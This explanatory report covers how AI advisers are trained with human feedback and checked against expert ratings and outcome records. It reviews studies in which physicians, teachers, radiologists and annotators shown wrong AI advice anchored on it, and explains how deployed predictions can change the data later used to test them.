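# When AI advice shapes both the experts who rate it and the outcomes used to test it

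## How an AI adviser is trained and checked

An AI adviser is a system that recommends an action or predicts an outcome where mistakes have serious consequences, such as which patient needs a scan, which pupil needs extra teaching, or who gets a scarce treatment. Developers and hospitals mostly check these systems by asking experts to rate the advice and by comparing it with records of what happened to the people concerned. Both the ratings and the records can partly reflect the advice being tested. An expert who has just read the model's answer may judge differently from one who has not, and a patient whose doctor followed the advice may fare differently from one whose doctor never saw it.

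A hypothetical hospital has too few places for intensive rehabilitation after knee replacement. A model uses each patient's age, body weight, existing illnesses and fitness to predict how well the patient will recover, then writes a recommendation for either the intensive programme or ordinary physiotherapy. Physicians rate a sample of the recommendations. Some months later, the hospital checks its recovery records to see whether the patients with good predictions did well. Ewen Harrison, a professor of surgery and data science at the University of Edinburgh, described the prediction part of this example in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms*, a set of comments for journalists from April 2025. This report adds the written recommendations and the physicians who rate them, which makes the example closer to how developers build chatbots.

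### From comparisons to a reward model

Physicians can usually say which of two rehabilitation recommendations they would rather see a patient get, even though nobody can write down a formula for good advice. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from these judgements. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides the method into three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model to get higher scores from the reward model.

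Developers train a reward model on human ratings or comparisons so that it can score answers. It is usually a language model with a different final layer. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, researchers took a fine-tuned version of GPT-3, removed its last layer, and trained it to output a single number for a given prompt and response.

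To get from "this physician picked A over B" to a number, developers generally use the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. It treats each item as having a hidden strength, and each choice as a noisy reading of those strengths. If the two recommendations have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a judge prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

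Training adjusts the scores to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all the comparisons.

Suppose 100 physicians compare the same two recommendations for the same patient, and 80 choose A. The best-fitting gap between the scores of A and B is $\ln(80/20) \approx 1.39$, because $\sigma(1.39) \approx 0.80$. The loss is then 0.22 for each physician who chose A and 1.61 for each who chose B, for an average of 0.50. A gap of zero gives an average of 0.69. A gap of 3 gives 0.65, because the loss for each physician who chose B rises to 3.05. The loss depends only on the gap, so scores of 1.39 and 0 fit exactly as well as 101.39 and 100.

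The calculation does not include the 80 physicians' reasons. The gap is 1.39 whether they weighed the patient's heart disease or saw a note that the hospital's model favours A. Because one network scores every recommendation, including the many that no physician will ever read, a consistent pattern in the ratings can affect scores well beyond the cases where it appeared.

The reward model then stands in for the physicians during training. The language model writes a recommendation for a patient, the reward model scores the whole text, and a learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring texts become more likely. With $\pi$ for the adviser in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the model it started from, the usual objective is

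$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right),$$

where $x$ is the patient description, $y$ the recommendation, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ a measure of how far the adviser's spread of answers has moved from the starting model's. A large $\beta$ keeps the adviser near its starting point. A small one gives the algorithm more freedom to chase the score. The penalty is there because the score is, as Lambert puts it, at best a proxy, and a model that optimises a proxy hard enough tends to drift away from what the proxy stood for.

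Other methods use the same comparisons with fewer steps. In rejection sampling, developers generate several answers, keep those with the best reward scores and fine-tune the model on them. Direct alignment methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model on the chosen and rejected pairs. Training has also become more elaborate since 2022. According to Lambert, the leading models of 2026 go through many rounds of training, and much of the reinforcement learning now uses rewards that a program can verify, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. No such program can verify a recommendation about a knee patient, so human judgement is still needed at some stage.

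The big developers have only partly disclosed how they use expert feedback in training. OpenAI (2026), introducing its healthcare products in January, wrote that more than 260 physicians had reviewed over 600,000 model outputs and that their feedback had "directly informed model training". By June the count had passed 700,000, and OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how the feedback becomes rubrics (lists of criteria for grading an answer) and evaluation criteria. OpenAI doesn't say in either announcement whether it fits a reward model to the physicians' ratings. The hospital with its reward model is therefore a textbook case rather than a description of a particular product.

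### Approval, outcome and benefit

The hospital can now collect two numbers about its adviser. **Expert approval** is how highly expert raters judge the advice, and the **observed outcome** is what the records show about the patient afterwards. The hospital wants to know the **true benefit**, which is how much better patients fare with the advice than they would have without it.

Physicians' approval of a recommendation, the patient's outcome and the benefit of following the recommendation can easily differ. A fit 55-year-old gets the intensive programme on the model's recommendation and is walking well by spring, but would have walked just as well after ordinary physiotherapy, so the good outcome doesn't reflect any benefit from the recommendation. A frailer patient ends up with a stiff, painful knee but would have lost the use of it altogether without the programme, so the benefit was large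 even though the recorded outcome looks bad. Physicians may have approved both recommendations, or neither.

Statisticians write the difference using two potential outcomes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) uses $Y_t$ for a patient's outcome under treatment $t$. The same notation works for advice, with $Y_1$ as the patient's outcome if the doctor has the model's advice and $Y_0$ as the outcome if not. The true benefit for that patient is $Y_1 - Y_0$, or $Y_0 - Y_1$ if a higher $Y$ is worse.

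Only one of the two outcomes ever happens. Once the doctor has read the advice and the patient has gone through rehabilitation, nobody can observe $Y_0$, the outcome without the advice. Trying the other option later does not help, because by then the knee has healed or failed to heal and the patient no longer starts from the same condition. The outcome of a similar patient treated without the advice can stand in for $Y_0$, but it is only as good as the similarity. A hospital can estimate the average of $Y_1 - Y_0$ over a group, but it needs a comparison group that differs in no relevant way except the advice.

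The comparison is between advice and no advice, not between treatment and no treatment. If the doctors would have sent a patient to the intensive programme anyway, the recommendation has no benefit, however well the programme works. Old records are also a poor guide to $Y_0$. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues point out in *The Risks of Risk Assessment* that most prediction models come from observational data in which some patients had already received the treatment that the model should help to decide on. Patients in such data may have done well because of the treatment, so a model that predicts "good recovery" for a similar patient is not predicting what would happen if the hospital withheld the treatment.

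### Automation bias and anchoring

An AI adviser can also bias the experts who rate it, before any patient gets better or worse. **Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little independent checking. It may lead a physician to go along with a wrong recommendation, or to miss a danger because the model did not flag it. **Anchoring** is the pull of a first suggestion on a later judgement, whether the suggestion comes from a model or from a colleague's guess on the chart.

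The two often occur together and look alike to an observer, because both bring the physician's answer closer to the model's. One way to distinguish them is to vary who physicians are told the suggestion came from. If they follow it just as closely when they believe it came from a junior doctor, then they weren't influenced by the fact that a machine produced it.

Experts may agree with a model because it is right, and a physician who changes an opinion after reading a good argument is doing the job properly, so agreement alone does not show undue influence. Researchers therefore compare assisted judgements, which experts make after seeing the model's output, with unassisted ones, which they make without it. They score both against a reference standard, the answers they treat as correct. Cases in which the model is wrong are the most informative, because an expert who moves towards the model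 in those cases moves away from the correct answer. The reference standard must not come from experts who have read the model's output.

### Scoring predictions against records

When the hospital turns to its recovery records, it will most likely compute two things.

One measure is discrimination, usually reported as the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUC is the probability that the model gave a higher predicted chance of recovery to a randomly chosen patient who recovered well than to a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting half. For example, if two patients who recovered well had predictions of 0.9 and 0.6, and two who did not had 0.7 and 0.2, the model ranks three of the four possible pairs correctly, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

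The other is calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Ian Simpson, a professor of biomedical informatics at Edinburgh, describes it in the Science Media Centre comments as how reliable the probabilities are. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 patients a 70% chance of recovery, about 70 of them recover.

A model can be well calibrated without having a high AUC, and vice versa. Halving all of its predictions ruins the calibration but leaves the AUC unchanged, because the ranking stays the same. Predicting the hospital's average recovery rate for every patient gives good calibration but an AUC of 0.5. Both measures compare predictions with observed outcomes, and neither uses $Y_0$. Van Amsterdam and colleagues are referring to this omission when they say that a model's value does not follow directly from its accuracy.

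### Predictions that change their own data

Ordinary machine learning treats the data as fixed: the model describes the patients, and the patients take no notice. **Performative prediction** is prediction that changes the data it is later tested on, because people act on it. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, survey the formal framework, which Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020. Its central object is the distribution map $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$. For a model with parameters $\theta$, it gives the distribution of data that the world produces once that model is in use. With $\ell(z;\theta)$ for the model's loss on a data point $z$, the performative risk is

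$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right],$$

the average error of a model on the data that it has itself brought about.

People who run such models commonly retrain them. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, describes the routine as training on the new data, deploying again and repeating, and counts chatbots and AI assistants among the systems it applies to. Retraining comes to rest at a stable point. A model $\theta_{PS}$ is **performatively stable** if it has the lowest loss on the data it produced,

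$$\theta_{PS} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right],$$

so that retraining on those data gives back the same model. A model $\theta_{PO}$ is **performatively optimal** if no other model has a lower performative risk:

$$\theta_{PO} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right].$$

The formulas differ only in the data used to evaluate the candidate models. The stability formula evaluates every candidate on the same data, while the optimality formula evaluates each on the data it would itself produce. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that this makes stability far easier to check, because a developer needs only one model and its data. To certify that a model is optimal, the developer must know how the world would respond to all the others. In general, neither property implies the other.

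One of the survey's running examples is about American school districts that predict each pupil's chance of graduating and spend more on those with low predictions. A made-up school with the opposite incentive makes the arithmetic simple. It gives every pupil the same predicted chance $\theta$, teachers try harder when $\theta$ is higher, and as a result a share $0.2 + 0.5\theta$ of the pupils graduates. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for graduating, 0 for not). If the school first predicts 0.8, 60% graduate, so it retrains and predicts 0.6. With further retraining, 50% graduate, then 45%, and the sequence approaches 0.4. At that stable point the school predicts 40% and 40% graduate, so the prediction is perfectly calibrated.

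The performative risk is $0.2 + 0.1\theta$, so the stable point, where the risk is 0.24, is not the optimum. The risk is lowest, at 0.20, when the school predicts that nobody will graduate, and only 20% then do. It is highest, at 0.30, when the school predicts that everyone will graduate, and 70% then do. "Optimal" in this framework means having the lowest prediction error after deployment, and in this school the pupils do worst under the optimal model.

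The framework also leaves out the school before it had any model. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) makes this point formally. Perdomo and colleagues do not consider the case without deployment, so the effect of deploying a model cannot be defined in their terms. Suppose 40% of pupils graduate under the perfectly calibrated stable model. If 50% graduated before, the model has lowered the graduation rate by ten percentage points, and if 30% did, it has raised the rate by ten. The distribution map, the stable point and the performative risk are identical in both cases. Measuring the model's true benefit requires $Y_0$, the outcome without any model, which more data from the deployed model cannot supply.

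### Two ways for advice to reach its own checks

The model's advice can influence a physician's ratings whenever the physician reads it before judging, even if no patient is treated. A physician working through invented cases can anchor on the model's recommendation and mark it as the better of two. That mark enters the comparison data and widens the fitted gap between the two scores, which makes the next version of the adviser more likely to give the same advice.

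Advice also affects the records when somebody acts on it, however independent the raters are. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews how models' effects feed back into them, and separates loops in which earlier predictions shape the training or validation data from loops in which a decision changes the outcome itself. Such a decision can make a prediction look wrong or help it come true. In the paper's example of a self-negating prediction, a hospital model flags a patient as likely to be back soon after discharge, staff arrange follow-up care, the patient stays well, and the prediction looks wrong. In its self-fulfilling example, a forecast of death leads a clinical team to withdraw life-saving treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues use "self-fulfilling" in a narrower, technical sense, for a model whose AUC after deployment is at least as high as before.

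The ratings and the recovery records need separate precautions. The hospital can protect the ratings by hiding the model's answer from the physicians who rate it until they have written their own recommendation. This doesn't protect the recovery records, because the doctors on the ward still use the model's answer to decide who gets the intensive programme.

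## Physicians and teachers shown wrong AI advice

A hospital that trains a reward model on physicians' ratings relies on those physicians to notice bad advice. Physicians should be better at this than most people, especially if they have also learned how language models fail. Several research groups have tested whether professionals notice bad advice by giving them advice the researchers knew was wrong.

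### The Lahore trial

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues report a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to prompt them, and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six short written cases about invented patients. They could use ordinary diagnostic resources and, if they wanted, read a recommendation from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half of the physicians got error-free recommendations for all six cases. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six.

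Under the rubric in the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for up to three plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed each one, their top choice of diagnosis, and up to three sensible next steps. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group they came from.

Physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those with partly wrong advice averaged 73.3%, a raw gap of 11.6 points. In the preprint, the adjusted gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the top diagnosis alone, the groups scored 90.5% and 76.1%, and the adjusted gap was 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

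These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the physicians in the error group got sound advice on three cases. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the adjusted gap on the other three was about 28 points. Reading the advice was also optional, and about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

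The trial was small, with 22 physicians per group instead of the 25 the researchers had planned in order to detect a gap of 8 points. The physicians all came from one country and worked on written cases under a time limit, without examining patients. Because the researchers wrote the errors themselves, the trial doesn't measure how often GPT-4o or its successors make such mistakes.

A bigger problem for interpreting the 14-point gap is that no group worked without AI. Some of the gap may be harm from the wrong advice, and some may be help that the other group got from the right advice. A 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues did have an unaided baseline. According to McKnight's Senior Living, clinicians' accuracy on three diagnoses was 73.0% without AI. It rose by 2.9 points when they saw a standard model's predictions and fell by 11.3 points when they saw a systematically biased model's.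 The gap between good and bad advice was therefore 14.2 points, close to the Lahore figure, and about four fifths of it was harm relative to working without AI. The tasks were different, so the split in Lahore could be too. Adding explanations to the biased predictions raised accuracy only from 61.7% to 63.9%. This improvement was not statistically significant, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

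### Wrong information from any source

The Lahore trial shows that trained physicians failed to filter out the planted errors, but it doesn't show whether a machine's authority contributed to the gap. Wrong information from any source can lower accuracy, so a physician whom ChatGPT misled might have done just as badly with a wrong note from a colleague. The trial can't rule this out because both groups knew that their advice came from ChatGPT, and no group saw the same errors attributed to another source.

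If a wrong suggestion shifts a physician's rating, the hospital's reward model is trained on the shifted rating, whether the cause is automation bias or anchoring. The distinction matters more for the remedy. Hiding the source of the advice would help if physicians defer to it because it comes from a machine, but if the content sways them, the hospital has to hide the content.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether people defer to advice because it comes from a machine, using a preregistered experiment with 1,339 working teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one pupil's exercise with five answers, each marked correct or incorrect, and a grade of 5 out of 10. The researchers randomly varied whether the grade was attributed to a colleague or to an algorithm. They also varied whether the 5 was too harsh (four answers were correct,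 so the fair grade was 8) or too lenient (one was correct, so the fair grade was 2). The teacher then gave a grade, and the researchers measured its distance from the fair one, which was 3 if the teacher kept the 5 and 0 if the teacher calculated the grade from the marked answers.

When the suggested grade was too harsh, teachers ended up about 1.4 points from the fair grade if they believed the suggestion came from a colleague and about 1.6 if they believed it came from an algorithm. The adjusted difference was 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the distance under the human label. When the suggested grade was too lenient, the distances were about 1.9 and 1.8, and the adjusted difference of −0.11 was indistinguishable from zero. However, the interval for that estimate, −0.63 to 0.41, is wide enough to include a label effect as large as the one for harsh grades.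 Goulas and colleagues provide better support for the asymmetry by analyzing both versions together, where they found that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient suggestions.

Much of this fits the sceptic's objection. Teachers who thought a colleague had set the harsh grade left almost half of the three-point error in place, even though they could work out the correct answer from the list in front of them. Attributing the grade to an algorithm added 0.3 points to an error of 1.4. So there is a machine-specific effect, at least for harsh grades, but it is small compared with the error that remained under either label. Some of that error may not be anchoring, because no group graded the same exercise without a suggestion, and some teachers may have thought that four right answers out of five deserved a 7.

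Goulas and colleagues suggest that the label mattered only for harsh grades because harshness looks like competence. After the teachers had finished grading, they were asked what they thought of the grader. In the harsh version, perceived ability statistically accounted for 73% of the label effect and perceived responsibility for 47% (the shares overlap). This is weak evidence about motives, because the teachers may have been justifying a grade they had already given. The explanation also fits poorly with the paper's descriptive results, in which teachers rated human graders as more able than algorithms in both versions.

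In the harsh version, the label clearly affected teachers under 51 (0.46 points), those with a postgraduate degree (0.44) and those who rated their own technological literacy highly (0.49). The effect was small and indistinguishable from zero among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree and those who rated their technological literacy lower. This is a concern for anyone choosing people to oversee an AI system, because they may favor candidates with more education and technological literacy. Some of the confidence intervals overlap, so the differences between groups are less certain than the effects within them. Years of teaching made no significant difference.

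The checklist made the task easier than real grading, and Goulas and colleagues point out that ambiguity, time pressure or fatigue could make the AI advice influence teachers more or less. Physicians rating a recommendation for a knee patient get no list of correct statements.

### Does experience protect a rater?

The Lahore physicians had training in AI, which is different from long experience in the task itself. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Thomas Dratsch of University Hospital Cologne and colleagues, examined the role of experience. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting what a mammogram shows. The radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the AI. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the suggestions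 for the first ten mammograms were always correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups were almost equally accurate. When they were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still chose the wrong category more often than the right one. In the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Dratsch called it surprising that even highly experienced readers were affected. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* adds that inexperienced readers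 had less confidence in their own ratings, which may partly explain why they followed the wrong suggestions so easily.

Experienced readers did better in a smaller study of brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged the same 20 cases with and without AI annotations, some of which marked an aneurysm where there was none. Inexperienced readers rated such cases as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with the false annotation. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. That last result probably rests on about three people, since the nine readers were split into three groups.

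Neither study compared professionals with lay people, who do much of the rating work in ordinary AI development. An August 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* included both. According to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), participants diagnosed skin lesions from images after seeing either an AI prediction alone or a prediction with supporting material, such as an explanation from a language model. When the AI was wrong, lay people's accuracy fell by 14.6% with the prediction alone and by 21.1% with the explanation. Primary care physicians were much more resistant to explanations that contradicted their judgement, and their confidence matched their accuracy better when they saw explanations.

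So expertise protects against wrong advice, and we can't assume that results from crowdworkers apply to physicians. But the protection varies a great deal between tasks. One plausible reason is that some advice is easier to check. A physician looking at a photograph of a lesion can compare the explanation with the picture. In a written case, a wrong diagnosis can fit most of the listed findings, and an overworked rater may accept it without checking the rest. None of these experiments directly varied how easy the advice was to check, so this explanation is a guess.

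Results from actual clinics are scarcer, and one points the other way. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers compared the notes physicians wrote after consultations with and without the chatbot's help. A classifier could hardly tell them apart, and the notes did not differ significantly on history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. The researchers read this as compelling evidence that the physicians weren't directly adopting the chatbot's assessments. The result is reassuring about wholesale copying but less informative about wrong advice, because nobody planted errors, and a physician who agrees with a correct assessment writes much the same note either way. A few bad cases among many good ones could also leave the overall comparison unchanged.

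### Warning physicians about doubtful answers

A warning at the right moment might stop physicians from accepting errors, even if training doesn't. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a second randomised trial from the Lahore group. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians worked through six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and this time both groups got deliberate errors in three of the six. The control group saw only the recommendations, while the other group also saw a two-part nudge. The first part reported ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to give physicians realistic expectations. The second gave a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each case, based on the average of three language models from different families.

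The physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is a useful gain, though the interval runs from almost nothing to about the size of the gap in the earlier trial. Because all the physicians received AI advice containing errors, the trial can't show how much of the harm from those errors the nudge prevented. It also can't separate the effects of the nudge's two parts, because each physician got both or neither.

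The traffic light is itself AI advice. A physician who distrusts ChatGPT because three other models disagreed with it is better advised, but relies on AI as much as before. This kind of check is also well suited to planted errors, because there is no particular reason for other models to share a mistake that a researcher wrote by hand. If a mistake comes from something common to many models, such as an outdated guideline in their training data, the three checking models could well agree with it, and the physician would see a green light beside a wrong answer. The traffic light may still be worthwhile for treatment decisions, but when ratings are supposed to check a model against human judgement, it makes them depend more on model output.

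### Unaided judgement after months with AI

An alternative, discussed in a later section, is to collect judgements from experts who have not seen the model's answer. This works only if their unaided judgement has not worsened. Physicians who have used an AI system for months may work differently even when it is off.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such a change at four endoscopy centres in Poland. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. The system was then on or off depending on the date. The researchers measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. They compared this rate for colonoscopies done without AI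 in the three months before the introduction and the three months after it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of detection were 0.69 times their earlier level.

The rate in the later period was 25.3% with AI. A trial that compared AI days with non-AI days would therefore show a gain of 2.9 points. But the rate with AI was 3.1 points lower than the rate before anyone used AI, although that difference was not statistically significant. If exposure to AI weakened the doctors' unaided work, the non-AI days no longer show how they would have done if they had never used the system, and the true benefit is smaller than the trial suggests. Budzyń and colleagues suggest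 this may explain part of the gains in earlier randomised trials. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, replies that the idea is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's control group had used AI.

All of this depends on whether AI caused the drop, which an observational study can't establish. After AI was introduced, the date determined whether it was on, but the months before and after its introduction were not randomly assigned. On 1 January 2022, in the middle of the later period, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have differed in ways the records don't capture. The doctors may also have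 been more rushed. The researchers had no data on withdrawal time, the time spent inspecting the bowel while removing the scope, which would help to show this. The largest falls came at the two centres with the highest starting rates, but chance alone also tends to produce this pattern when an unusually good period ends. The average number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per colonoscopy did not change.

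In a letter with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the drop but dispute that it is simply a loss of skill. They distinguish automation bias, which happens on the spot, from skill reallocation, which happens over time as a doctor leaves a task to a reliable tool, practises it less and attends to other things. They consider reallocation harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues called their own study hypothesis-generating.

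A prospective trial in Norway did not find the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after AI use. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% after its removal. The figures for inexperienced doctors were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, but after adjustment only the rise during AI use was statistically significant.

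The two studies do not directly conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once the AI is gone. Their measure also leaves out small polyps, so it could miss a decline in detecting them. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12, which is still compatible with a moderate decline. The inexperienced doctors had gained, on average, more than a year of practice by the last phase, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill.

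Okumura and colleagues reported that doctors in Japan continued to improve at unaided detection over three years of AI use, particularly the high performers. A letter about that study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that in the same data, doctors found significantly more large adenomas and invasive cancers when the AI was off. The letter suggests that the system may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. If so, the adenoma detection rate is a poor measure of whether AI has made doctors better or worse.

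Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials. To isolate the effect of exposure to AI, researchers would have to randomise doctors rather than dates. They would assign some doctors to work with AI for months and others to work without it, then compare both groups with the AI switched off.

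## Annotators who review a model's own labels

In the experiments with planted errors, the researchers knew the right answers, so a physician who accepted a wrong suggestion lost points. Developers often have no answer key and have to make one from people's judgements. If those people see the model's answers first, every answer they accept, right or wrong, goes into the key and raises the model's score.

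Teams often have annotators review a model's labels because this is quicker than labelling from nothing. Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025), in *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, had a language model label Polish texts for 24 emotions and other qualities, and asked two annotators to check a sample. The annotators first corrected the model's labels on 40 texts. When they then worked without seeing the labels, agreement fell only slightly, but the work took about 50% longer. The team went back to showing the labels, had the annotators correct another 160 texts, and reported strong alignment between the model and human judgement. On a measure of agreement about which labels apply, the model scored 0.82 and 0.80 with the two annotators, who scored 0.79 with each other. Two people editing the same draft would tend to agree with it at least as much as with each other, though the round without visible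 labels suggests that much of the agreement did not depend on seeing them.

### GPT-4 scored with and without its own help

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how much a model gains when people review its labels. In the preregistered experiment, 410 crowdworkers tagged quotes from recorded community conversations. The main dataset had 200 quotes from New Yorkers talking about the pandemic and their COVID-19 vaccine decisions. Workers ticked whichever of 20 tags applied, such as "Family & Friends" for an influence on a health decision, or "Mistrust or Skepticism" about the vaccine. Five workers tagged each quote in each version of the task, and nobody took part in more than one version.

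The control group saw only the quotes. Three other groups also saw tags that GPT-4 had chosen. The first saw them in a list headed "Suggested tags", the second in the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI", and the third as highlighted options on the form. The researchers repeated the "Suggested tags" condition with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model. They also repeated the control and "Suggested tags" conditions on 200 quotes from Boston, with a different set of tags.

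A majority vote turned the workers' ticks into an answer key: a tag counted as correct for a quote if at least three of the five workers gave it. Schroeder and colleagues then compared the model's tags with the key using the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's tags that are in the key) and recall (the share of the key's tags that the model found):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times \text{shared tags}}{\text{model's tags} + \text{key's tags}}.$$

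F1 is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Suppose a model gives a tag to 20 quotes, the workers give the same tag to 10, and 8 quotes are in both sets. Precision is 0.40, recall is 0.80 and F1 is 16/30, or 0.53. Now suppose the workers see the model's choices and accept 8 of the 12 they would otherwise have left out. The answer key grows to 18 quotes, 16 of them shared, and F1 rises to 32/38, or 0.84, even though the model's tags haven't changed.

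In the experiment, GPT-4's average F1 across the 20 tags was 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its plain list. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the workers had seen its suggestions. The increase varied widely between tags. GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76 for health education by community organisations but stayed at 0.81 for discussion of life after the pandemic.

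The suggestions also changed what the labeled quotes appeared to show about New Yorkers. Unassisted workers found 4 quotes in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while workers who saw GPT-4's list found 19. A health department planning its next campaign could draw quite different conclusions from the two sets of labels.

Workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions showed few obvious signs of carelessness. They spent 66 to 79 seconds on each quote, compared with 54 for the control group, although some of the extra time went on a question about the quality of the suggestions. They also reported more confidence in their answers and failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the control group. Telling workers that the tags came from AI made little difference to how many they accepted. This fits the result with Greek teachers, who were influenced much less by the source of a suggested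 grade than by the grade itself, although workers who weren't told the source may have guessed it.

Medical researchers have names for these problems. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* uses "diagnostic review bias" for cases where the person interpreting the reference standard knows the result of the test under study. A worker who reads GPT-4's tags before choosing introduces this bias. "Incorporation bias" occurs when the test is part of the reference standard, which makes the test look more accurate than it is. A worker who simply keeps GPT-4's tags comes close to introducing incorporation bias.

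### Agreement among people who saw the same suggestion

Developers commonly check labels by asking several people to label the same item. If people work separately, they have little reason to make the same mistake, so their agreement is some evidence that they are right. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they all saw the same suggestion from the model, because it can lead them to make the same mistake.

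Schroeder and colleagues calculated what share of GPT-4's suggested tags the workers also gave, using three thresholds for how many workers had to agree:

| Workers who gave the tag | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions, across the three displays |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

With the highlighted form, 38% of the suggested tags were applied by all five workers, almost five times the share in the control group. The workers had all started from GPT-4's choice, so their agreement did not independently confirm it, though it might seem to for someone who saw only the finished labels. Requiring a higher level of agreement would not make their judgments independent.

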